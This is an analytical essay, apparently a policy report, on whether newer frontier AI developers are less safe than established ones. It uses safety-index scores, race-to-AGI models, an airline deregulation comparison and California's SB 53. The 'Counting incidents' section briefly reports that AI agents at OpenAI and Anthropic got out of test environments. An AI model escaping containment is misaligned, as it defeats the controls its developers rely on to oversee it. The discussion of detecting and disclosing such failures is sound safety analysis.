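| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The three youngest companies all failed, but the next youngest, Anthropic, came first. A rank correlation, written ρ, summarizes how closely the two rankings agree. It is 1 if the older company always scores higher, −1 if the younger one always does, and about 0 if age and score are unrelated. With tied ranks the formula is:

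ρ = (A + B − Σd²) / (2√(AB))

Here d is the difference between a company's two ranks. A and B are the sums of squared distances from the average rank, one for each set of ranks. With Σd² = 48, A = 58 and B = 60, ρ is 70 / 118, or 0.59. Older companies therefore tend to score higher, but Anthropic alone contributes more than half of the disagreement between the rankings.

The result also depends on which founding date one uses.

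| Measure of age | ρ, all nine | ρ without Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Founding of the company | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Founding of the original laboratory | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Start of the laboratory in its present form | 0.34 | 0.29 |

The last row dates Google DeepMind from its 2023 merger and Meta from the creation of its new laboratory in 2025. Treating both as young shrinks the correlation by almost half. The column without Anthropic shows how much one company can affect the result, but there is no good reason to leave Anthropic out, because a young company with the best score is evidence against the idea that young developers are less careful.

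### What nine companies can show

If age and score were unrelated, a correlation of at least 0.59 in either direction would occur by chance about one time in ten. A rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 0.9, so the data are consistent with anything from no relation to a very close one. Airline researchers also had too few crashes to study, but they could wait for more flights. There may never be enough frontier AI developers to settle the question this way.

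The failure of all three youngest companies is more striking, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. If age had nothing to do with the ranking, they would take the bottom three places only one time in 84. However, this pattern drew attention only after the scores were out, and many other patterns would have looked just as striking.

The correlation also depends on which companies were included. The institute selected mainly on capability, but it also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which may have helped Mistral get onto the list. Without Mistral, the correlation drops to 0.44. Young developers that never got near the frontier weren't included, so we don't know how they would have scored.

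The three failing companies all started in the same year, just after ChatGPT set off a race to release AI assistants, so the effect of their age can't be separated from the effect of the conditions at their founding. If Carroll and Hannan are right that organizations founded amid intense competition stay weaker at every age, these companies should still score low in 2035, whereas their scores should improve if inexperience is the cause.

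### Four editions of the index

The institute has published the index four times, which already provides some evidence on whether scores improve with age. The first edition was the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). The summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) followed in July, and the winter edition (2025) in December. The last row of the table gives the rank correlation between company age and score in each edition.

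| Company | 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
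| ρ between age and score | 0.03 | 0.27 | −0.04 | 0.59 |

In December 2025, age and score were uncorrelated. Seven months later, the correlation was 0.59. The companies' order by age had not changed, so the difference came from the institute adding Mistral, xAI falling from fourth place to seventh, and Meta rising from sixth to fourth. A correlation that changes this much in seven months is a poor basis for predicting how the next new developer will behave.

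The companies' scores also did not improve steadily as they aged. Between the last two editions, seven of the eight scores fell and Meta's rose. Over the full year from July 2025, six of seven companies improved, but xAI's score fell by almost half.

Some of this movement probably reflects changes in who did the grading. Six reviewers took part in July 2025, eight in December, and seven in July 2026, after two left and one joined. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then more than halved within twelve months, and it seems unlikely that its safety practices changed that much. The institute also added two indicators in 2026, on serious incidents and military use.

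Comparing companies at the same age is more informative than following the whole group. Anthropic came first in 2024 with a score of 2.13, three years after it was founded. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each scored 0.65 or less three years after they were founded. The panels and indicators were not identical, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it. The number of years the companies have had to practice can't explain it either, since they were the same age when scored.

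### SaferAI's ratings

A second set of ratings shows almost no relation to the developer's age. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, scores twelve published safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 percent for a practice it doesn't mention, and a vague promise such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm one.

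| Company | Founded | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1975 | 18% |
| Nvidia | 1993 | 16% |
| Amazon | 1994 | 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 1998 (Google) | 20% |
| Naver | 1999 | 10% |
| Meta | 2004 | 21% |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 33% |
| G42 | 2018 | 24% |
| Cohere | 2019 | 8% |
| Anthropic | 2021 | 34% |
| Magic | 2022 | 11% |
| xAI | 2023 | 16% |

The rank correlation between a developer's age and its score is 0.02, or 0.18 without Anthropic. xAI did as well as Nvidia, which is thirty years older. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, but leaving G42 out would not produce a clear effect of age.

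This check is only partly independent, because the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for its safety framework domain and used some of its evidence, though the institute's reviewers did their own grading. Results also depend heavily on what a rater counts. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here because Meta's framework describes threats in more detail, while another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI's earlier ratings, from October 2024, gave Google DeepMind twice Meta's score, according to Semafor. SaferAI later switched from judging everything a company published to judging the framework alone.

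Old companies seem to bring some useful practices from the rest of their business. Microsoft got the highest marks for naming executives responsible for particular risks and for internal audits, because its AI framework falls under its ordinary corporate controls. Nvidia led on regular safety drills. These are the settled routines that Stinchcombe thought new organizations lacked. But Google DeepMind scored only 11 percent on governance, despite its parent's long history, while Anthropic scored 49 percent.

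Older companies also had little head start in writing safety frameworks, because the practice is so new. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that it introduced the idea in 2023 and that the first company policy followed that September. Anthropic, which was two years old at the time, has called its policy the first of its kind.

Age seems to matter more for whether a company has published a framework at all. SaferAI could rate only companies that had. AI companies began signing a promise to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks how they followed up. It lists six signatories that had published none, including Mistral and Z.ai (under its former name, Zhipu AI). All six started in 2019 or later. Two much older signatories, IBM and Samsung, had published something narrower.

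Eight of the ten signatories founded before 2019 had published a full framework, compared with four of the ten younger ones. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. This is weak evidence that young companies are slower to write down their rules, but among companies that have done so, age doesn't predict how good the rules are.

### Size, country and openness

Even if the 2023 companies are less careful, their age may not be the reason. Size is another possible explanation, as it was for trucking firms. A developer with a few hundred employees may not be able to spare people for risk assessments that Google can easily staff. But Alibaba is enormous and its cloud division scored only 0.87, while Amazon and Microsoft came out near the middle of SaferAI's list. Lack of money can hardly explain xAI's grade either, since SpaceX owns the company. The reviewers found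 no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

Country accounts for more of the pattern than age does. The three Chinese companies scored between 0.47 and 0.88, below every American company except xAI. Among the five American companies, the correlation between age and score is only 0.10.

These scores may understate how careful Chinese developers are. China's government relies on binding rules, such as security assessments before release, so a Chinese company may see little reason to write its own framework, whereas American companies tend to publish voluntary promises. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law to reduce this bias. But it found that no binding national rule in China explicitly addressed the most extreme risks from frontier AI, so obeying Chinese law would not replace a company framework for those risks.

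Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release open-weight models, whose customers can add safety controls to suit their needs. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai are also known mainly for open-weight models, and all four companies scored below 1.

Mistral has a point, because some indicators reward control that an open developer gives up. One measures whether a company stops customers from training away a model's safeguards, and no company can stop them once the model is on their own computers. That indicator may still be fair, because a safeguard that anyone can remove is a real weakness, although open release also lets outsiders examine the model. A company that releases its models openly can also still publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers. Mistral has no framework, and it got an F for governance and accountability.

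The aims of founders and managers may matter more than any of these. Anthropic wrote a commitment to responsible development into its charter, whereas the reviewers wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. Leaders can also change the course of a company of any age. The reviewers noticed that Meta, at 22 years old, took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership. This explanation fits the scores well but is hard to test, because people tend to infer a company's aims from the conduct those aims are supposed to explain.

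### Silence or carelessness?

The biggest difficulty with the index is that it measures what companies reveal. In July 2026, the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. If answering were unrelated to the score, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. The same thing happened in December 2025, when xAI answered and Meta did not.

xAI then stopped answering and fell three places, while Meta started answering and rose two. xAI's steepest falls were in governance, from D to F, and information sharing, from C to D. In both domains a company that says less gives reviewers less to credit. Meta's largest gain was also in information sharing, from D− to D+, while its grade for current harms fell.

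Companies that answer the survey could score higher for three reasons. Answering is itself one of the 37 indicators, though that can't account for much. It also lets reviewers credit practices they would otherwise not know about. And companies with good practices have more reason to answer. The Future of Life Institute accepts that it often can't tell a secretive company from a careless one. In the governance domain, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral.

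Benchmarks help here because outsiders can run the same tests on every company's models, whatever the company publishes. They make up four of the nine indicators for current harms. DeepSeek and Mistral did much worse on the benchmarks than the other companies. Across all nine indicators, the companies founded in 2023 took three of the four lowest grades, and the correlation between company age and grade is 0.53, about the same as for the overall score.

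That is better evidence of a real difference than the missing documents are. The products of two of the three youngest developers behaved less safely in tests, and xAI got an F partly because of reports that people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs. But the benchmarks cover a small part of what can go wrong, and one reviewer regarded passing them as "basic functionality". Meta, which was founded in 2004, also got the same D− for current harms as DeepSeek.

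A good safety framework doesn't guarantee that a developer will act safely either. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual report of test results, although its framework committed it to sharing them. An early draft of the framework had set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the limits on hacking ability, and the final version of the framework, published the month after the model's release, no longer contained them.

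### Pledges that established developers have weakened

Established developers have also gone back on written commitments. According to the reviewers, the four companies with the highest scores (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to specified dangers.

Anthropic had promised not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In its February 2026 framework, it promised only to consider pausing, depending on what competitors were doing. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. The reviewers also found that Google DeepMind had in effect canceled the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks.

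One argument for such conditions is that a careful developer that stops alone may lose its customers to a less careful one, and the dangerous model still gets built. In *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that even companies with the best intentions have an incentive to release products before their competitors do.

But when developers pledge to pause only if their competitors do, one unwilling developer can keep all of them from pausing. Suppose each of four developers has an independent 80 percent chance of being willing to pause when its rules require it. If the pledges are unconditional, an average of 3.2 developers will pause. If each developer pauses only when all the others do, all four will pause 41 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and otherwise none will. The average falls to about 1.6, even though each developer is as willing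 to pause as before.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that they would support a joint pause. None offered to pause first, and they did not define what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

The index hardly reflects the retreat. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− between December 2025 and July 2026, although one reviewer thought its change of policy had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers gave the new framework credit for its detail, which was still the greatest of the nine. SaferAI's 34 percent applies to the version before the change.

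The leading companies' remaining rules also leave a lot to their managers' discretion. OpenAI has a group of safety advisers, but its leaders can overrule them. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release that senior executives wanted. OpenAI told the institute that its staff had been using a model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. No company had run controlled trials of whether its current flagship model makes people better at causing serious harm. The highest overall grade was a C+, so even if established developers do better than newer ones, they don't do well.

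This weakens the case for treating established developers as safe, but it doesn't show that newer ones are safer. DeepSeek and Mistral had no published pause pledge to weaken. The reviewers judged xAI's limits on dangerous capabilities "effectively non-binding", because nothing in its framework connects them to decisions about release. The retreat suggests that practices may not simply improve with age. A developer risks little revenue by promising to pause while its models are weak and its sales are small. The promise becomes expensive once the developer has billions of dollars in revenue to lose, which usually happens later in its life.

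### Counting incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had got out of their test environments. It would be tempting to conclude that established developers have the worst record, since younger ones have disclosed less. But the number of incidents the public hears about depends on three things:

disclosed incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share of detected incidents disclosed

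Suppose one developer has 10 containment failures in a year, detects 80 percent of them and discloses three-quarters of those it detects, so the public hears of 6. Another has 20, detects a quarter and discloses 40 percent of those, so the public hears of 2. The second developer had twice as many failures but appears to have had a third as many. Lower detection and disclosure may also have made new Pennsylvania employers seem to have fewer injuries.

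Even a complete count would need a denominator, such as the number of agents each developer runs. A leading developer's models may also be better at escaping a test environment. If a weak model stays inside a badly secured environment, we can't infer how well its developer would contain a stronger model.

Some kinds of incidents are also easier for outsiders to see than others. Anyone could see the images that people made with Grok, so the public learned of that problem without xAI reporting it. But usually only the developer can see what a model does inside the developer's test environment, so failures to contain a model become public mostly when the developer chooses to report them. Outsiders can therefore compare young and old developers more fairly on harms that reach users than on containment failures.

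## Would more AI developers raise or lower the total risk?

How much new AI developers raise the risk for everyone depends on how safe they are compared with established ones, how much of the work they do, and how their rivals respond. Proof that they are less safe would therefore not be enough to measure the added risk.

### Average accidents and single catastrophes

Suppose incumbents have r accidents per unit of activity, new entrants have k times as many, and entrants do a share s of the activity. The average accident rate is then:

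(1 − s)r + skr = r × [1 + s(k − 1)]

New trucking firms had about twice as many crashes per vehicle as established ones, so we can set k to 2. If new firms did 10 percent of the driving, the average crash rate would be 1.1 times the established firms' rate. Even a large gap between new and established firms has little effect on the average while new firms are a small part of the industry.

This assumes that entrants take over work incumbents would have done. If they instead add 10 percent more driving, total crashes rise by 20 percent and crashes per mile by 9 percent.

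Average risk per user is a poor measure of total risk when one accident could be a catastrophe for everyone. Suppose three AI developers each have an independent 1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and a fourth enters with a 2 percent chance and 2 percent of the world's users. By the formula, average risk per user rises by 2 percent. But the chance of at least one catastrophe rises by nearly two-thirds, from 3.0 to 4.9 percent a year (1 − 0.99³ × 0.98).

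The increase would be smaller if the developers' risks were correlated. If they all use training methods with the same hidden flaw, the first capable enough model may cause a catastrophe no matter who builds it, so a fourth developer adds little risk. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes how developers' methods have become more alike. A newcomer far behind the frontier also adds little risk if its models are too weak to cause a catastrophe.

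### A race between teams

New developers can also make established ones less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this effect with a model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI.

Each team draws a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

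A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Enmity, e, ranges from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (the team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster). A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its safety, the benefit equals the cost:

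se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If this is more than 1, teams choose complete safety. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being careless, but carelessness still raises its chance of winning by as much as before.

A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risks. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second-best team divided by e, also capped at 1. The table gives the chance of disaster when e is 0.5, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

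| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but not when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With enmity between teams (e) at 0.5, five teams are safer than two once the importance of capability (µ) exceeds about 3.8.

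When capabilities are public, a newcomer's effect in this model depends on its capability, and the most dangerous newcomer is one that almost catches the leader. Suppose e is 0.5, the leader has a capability of 3.0 and the runner-up has 2.6. The leader's safety is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20 percent. A newcomer with a capability of 1.5 changes nothing. One with 2.9 cuts the lead to 0.1 and raises the chance of disaster to 80 percent. One with 3.6 takes the lead by 0.6, which is enough for it to choose complete safety.

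Developers that trail the leader may be more dangerous than this suggests, because in reality the AI of a developer that loses the race can also do harm. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who fell behind in a simplified race made more unsafe choices. However, this analysis was not planned in advance, and players risked only their own payoffs.

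The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that teams may need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise notes that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. The objection is convincing for a coding assistant, whose customers notice when it breaks their software, but less convincing for rare catastrophes, because customers can't observe the risk beforehand.

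### Newer models of the race

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms make the race more dangerous. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms moves resources from safety to speed.

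Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the researchers work, explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. When few firms compete, giving each one more resources can make the race safer, because they can spend more on both safety and speed.

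Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the effect of adding developers. Each lab chooses how much of its computing to spend on making its models more capable. It will accept a month's delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by at least:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much labs prefer earlier profits to later ones. κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term grows with N because each lab considers only its own share of the danger it creates for all of them. The second term also grows with N because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from.

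| Labs | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Computing spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.083 | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 4 | 0.106 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Takeoff here is the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A fifth lab makes no further difference because the labs already spend as much on capability as the model allows, which is everything except the 5 percent reserved for safety.

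These percentages are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set κ so that three labs would spend half their computing on capability. The model also assumes identical labs, so it describes a newcomer that starts out equal to the leaders.

The rise from 53 to 81 percent comes entirely from the labs' behavior, because the model keeps the industry's total danger at any given speed the same regardless of the number of labs. When Gan assumes that each lab adds its own danger, labs may spend less on capability as their number grows, but the total risk still rises from one lab to five in every case calculated.

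### Could rivals restrain each other?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that developers would not slow down even if a catastrophe would ruin them all. If one developer waits, its rival goes ahead, and a catastrophe hurts both equally whoever causes it. The decision therefore depends only on the prize for being first, not on the size of the catastrophe.

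Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. If their AI gets ahead of that research, they risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When that risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, racing and restraint can both be stable. When it is high, endless racing is not stable.

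The two models differ because Tan assumes the rival will advance whatever the other firm does, whereas Fudenberg and Koh assume the rival also wants to avoid disaster, which can benefit a firm that pauses. But restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release. A newcomer that works in secret could therefore make established developers less willing to pause, although a two-firm model can't show how large that effect would be.

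Competition can also make firms release products too late. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms decide when to release an AI product that may be unsafe. They may release it too early to win customers, or each may wait to learn from the other's release. Premature release is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. The model fits ordinary harms better than irreversible ones, because in it a firm can prevent further harm by withdrawing a product that proves unsafe.

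Most of these models assume that developers benefit from being first and that moving faster is more dangerous. Because the models share these assumptions, their agreement that more developers usually raise the risk is weaker evidence than several independent findings would be. The result could be different if customers rewarded safety more than speed.

### What the public gains from more developers

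Having only a few developers is also dangerous. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) warns that competition to dominate the market could give a few corporations trillions of dollars and great bargaining power. A single company with the best AI could decide who may use it and at what price. If hospitals and banks relied on one model, a fault in it could disrupt them all at once.

New developers reduce these dangers only if they are really independent. A newcomer that rents its computers from Google or adapts another company's model spreads power less than a fully independent one would.

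Businesses already try to avoid depending on one supplier. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), the share of enterprises using at least three model families rose from 68 to 81 percent in roughly a year, although only 11 percent of teams changed providers. The bank JPMorgan built its internal AI service so it could switch between outside models. But a customer gains less from a tenth supplier when it already has three good ones than from a second supplier when it has only one.

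### Does the airline comparison carry over?

Gains to users can outweigh a loss of safety. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) estimated how the deregulation of 1978 changed the number of annual deaths.

| Effect of deregulation | Change in deaths per year |
|---|---|
| New jet airlines | +1.3 |
| Airlines in financial trouble | +2.5 |
| Small commuter planes replacing larger ones | +5.2 to +8 |
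| Less driving | −205 to −307 |

Deregulation added 9 to 12 deaths a year in aviation but prevented more than 200 on the roads. It lowered fares by 8.6 percent and increased flights by 6.7 percent, and an earlier study by Bylow and Savage estimated that this cut driving by 2.2 percent. Per passenger mile, driving was about 47 times as deadly as flying.

The figure for new airlines is rough. They made 145,000 flights a year, and Savage assumed that their passengers' risk was 50 percent higher than the industry average of 17.7 deaths per million flights. Savage based that assumption on a combined count of accidents and incidents, most of which killed nobody. If the new airlines had been twelve times as deadly, as Barnett and Higgins found for the 1980s, they would have added about 28 deaths a year, still far fewer than the road deaths avoided.

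The reduction in road deaths came from deregulation as a whole, not from new airlines alone. But new airlines would have offset 1.3 deaths by producing less than 1 percent of that reduction, or 28 deaths by producing about 14 percent, so the conclusion is fairly robust.

The same conclusion would be harder to reach about AI. Cheaper flights saved lives because they replaced something much more dangerous. A new AI developer would also save lives if, for example, its low prices let a poor clinic start checking prescriptions for errors. If the clinic would otherwise have bought the same check from an incumbent for slightly more, the new developer would only save the clinic money.

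The possible harm from AI is also much larger. Suppose a new developer saves 10,000 lives a year but might cause a catastrophe that kills a billion people. An added risk of only 1 in 100,000 a year would cancel the benefit, and nobody can measure a developer's risk that precisely. Plane crashes were common enough to count, and even the worst killed hundreds of people.

Savage estimated the effect of financial strain on airline safety separately and found it small. In the race models, one of the main dangers is that a new AI developer pushes its rivals to hurry, but nobody has a comparable estimate of the size of this effect.

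The airline comparison still applies to AI harms that are limited and frequent, such as bad medical advice. Researchers could in principle count the people a new service helps and harms, then compare those totals with the results of whatever those people would have used instead. The comparison could support the entry of new developers, but it would not settle whether their entry raises or lowers catastrophic risk.

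### The argument over Anthropic's founding

If more developers usually make the race more dangerous, people who fear that race need a strong reason to start another AI company. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the company's main reason, which is that safety researchers need the most capable models. Some dangers may appear only in models near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic also wanted to put the latest safety research into real systems quickly.

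The founders already had large models at OpenAI, so this argument supports starting a new company only if the existing laboratories would not have given safety enough priority.

Anthropic acknowledged that its research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 but initially kept it for safety research, and began to release it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The delay is some evidence of restraint, though the company was small at the time and had few customers to lose.

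Supporters also hope that a careful developer will raise its rivals' standards. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to caution. Several rivals published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, though METR's proposal might have led them to do so anyway. Anthropic made its own commitment less convincing when it weakened its promise to pause.

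*Two Anthropics* raises another difficulty, which is that Anthropic must stay competitive in the technology it calls dangerous to influence its rivals. In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, an online discussion of the company's statement, one commenter similarly argued that OpenAI and Anthropic, both supposedly concerned with safety, were speeding each other up.

Tan explains how good intentions could have this effect. Suppose a developer believes its own AI has a 95 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 90 percent chance. Suppose also that the developer would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe and 20 by building the AI. Going first then has an expected loss of 0.05 × 1,000 + 20 = 70, even if success brings no profit, while letting the rival go first has an expected loss of 0.10 × 1,000 = 100. The developer therefore races, and the more it fears a catastrophe, the stronger its reason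 to race. If the rival is equally confident in itself, both race, although they can't both be the safer developer.

Even a lab that really held back might not reduce the risk much. In Gan's model, if one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. With just two racing labs, the chance would be 53 percent, so adding a very cautious third lab does not lower the risk. This comparison is rough because the model divides a fixed danger among however many labs there are. The model also holds safety research constant, so it leaves out Anthropic's main argument for its founding.

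Adding a frontier developer also makes a joint pause harder to arrange. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic saying that a meaningful slowdown would require "multiple well-resourced labs" in several countries to agree. In the earlier example of four developers that would each pause only if all the others did, a fifth would cut the chance of a joint pause from 41 to 33 percent.

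A safety-minded developer, however, may be more willing than most to slow down, and may press for an agreement to do so. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several of its other founders, and senior staff at its main rivals. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a shared view that slowing down alone would put any laboratory at too great a disadvantage.

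Whether Anthropic's founding reduced the total risk depends largely on what its staff, investors and customers would have done otherwise. If they had gone to a less careful developer, the frontier might have advanced about as fast, with less safety research. If many of them had stayed out of frontier AI, it might have advanced more slowly. Anthropic's safety grades are the highest of any developer, which shows that it takes more precautions than its rivals, but they don't show which of these outcomes would have happened without it.

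The case for founding another safety-focused AI company is probably weaker than it was in 2021. A new company can no longer be the first to adopt a safety framework, and several frontier developers already do safety research on their own models. It would need to offer something they lack, such as a better safety method, and show why it must build another frontier model to provide it.

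## What rules should a new AI developer face?

A rule for new AI developers can reduce risk only if it addresses a weakness they actually have and takes effect before they can do serious harm. The strictest duties in California and New York come too late because they apply only once a company has large sales, and a well-funded developer can train one of the world's most capable models long before then.

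### Four approaches

Governments could require a new developer to get a license, supervise it closely in its first years, help it with training and shared services, or exempt it from some duties while it is small or new.

| Approach | Weakness it addresses | Cost to the newcomer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| License before starting | Missing routines, lack of outside trust | Delay while wages and rent continue | Worked for ventilation in Boston-area nail salons; mixed for airlines |
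| Closer early supervision | Mistakes the staff haven't noticed | Staff time, possible orders to stop | Inspectors found many violations at new airlines, but nobody has tested the effect well |
| Training and shared services | Inexperience, lack of specialists | Some time and secrecy | Trained truck firms did better, but they had volunteered |
| Exemption | Lack of money and staff | None | Saves money, but no evidence that it improves safety |

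A licensing requirement forces a company to assign responsibilities before a mistake can hurt anyone. An AI regulator could ask who may halt a training run at night, then watch that person do it. A company has only plans to show on its first day, so the regulator would learn more by inspecting it just before its first large training run and again before its first release.

The evidence from nail salons applies only partly to AI. An inspector can see whether a salon has ventilation, but nobody yet knows how to prove that an advanced model is safe. A license could therefore guarantee particular precautions, such as secure storage of the model, but not safety. A newcomer also spends its endowment while it waits for a license. A company that spends $5 million a month would spend $30 million during a six-month wait, which is 1.5 percent of a $2 billion endowment but all of a $30 million one.

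Closer supervision makes sense partly because regulators know so little about a new company. Suppose one new developer in five has a serious flaw in how it contains its models, and an inspection finds such a flaw 80 percent of the time. After one clean inspection, the chance that a developer has the flaw drops from 20 to 4.8 percent. A second clean inspection lowers it to 1 percent, if that inspection is just as likely to find a flaw the first one missed. Because the first inspection lowers the chance most, inspectors should visit every new developer early and then concentrate on those with problems. GAO found that the FAA was not doing this with new airlines.

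Shared services make sense for tasks that every developer must do but few can do well alone. New York is setting up a center to test frontier systems independently and train safety experts, as Spangler (2026) reports in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that the center's researchers will study, among other things, whether AI systems can be manipulated or compromise privacy. A newcomer with a small safety team could use such a center to run tests it couldn't design itself, and customers might trust the center's results more than the company's own.

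But if all developers rely on the same tests, a flaw those tests miss could end up in every model. Outside testers also can't decide who inside the company has the authority to cancel a release.

Exempting a firm with low sales does little damage if the harm it can do grows with its sales. A new medical chatbot with 500 users can give bad advice to only 500 people. But a model that could help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even with one user, so low sales are a poor reason to exempt its developer.

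### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

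A company can do a training run of 10^26 operations before it has sold anything. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Character.AI raised slightly more than that before it had any revenue.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short report when it releases a model, covering the model's intended uses, any restrictions on its use and how to contact the company. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and must not silence or punish safety staff who report a serious danger.

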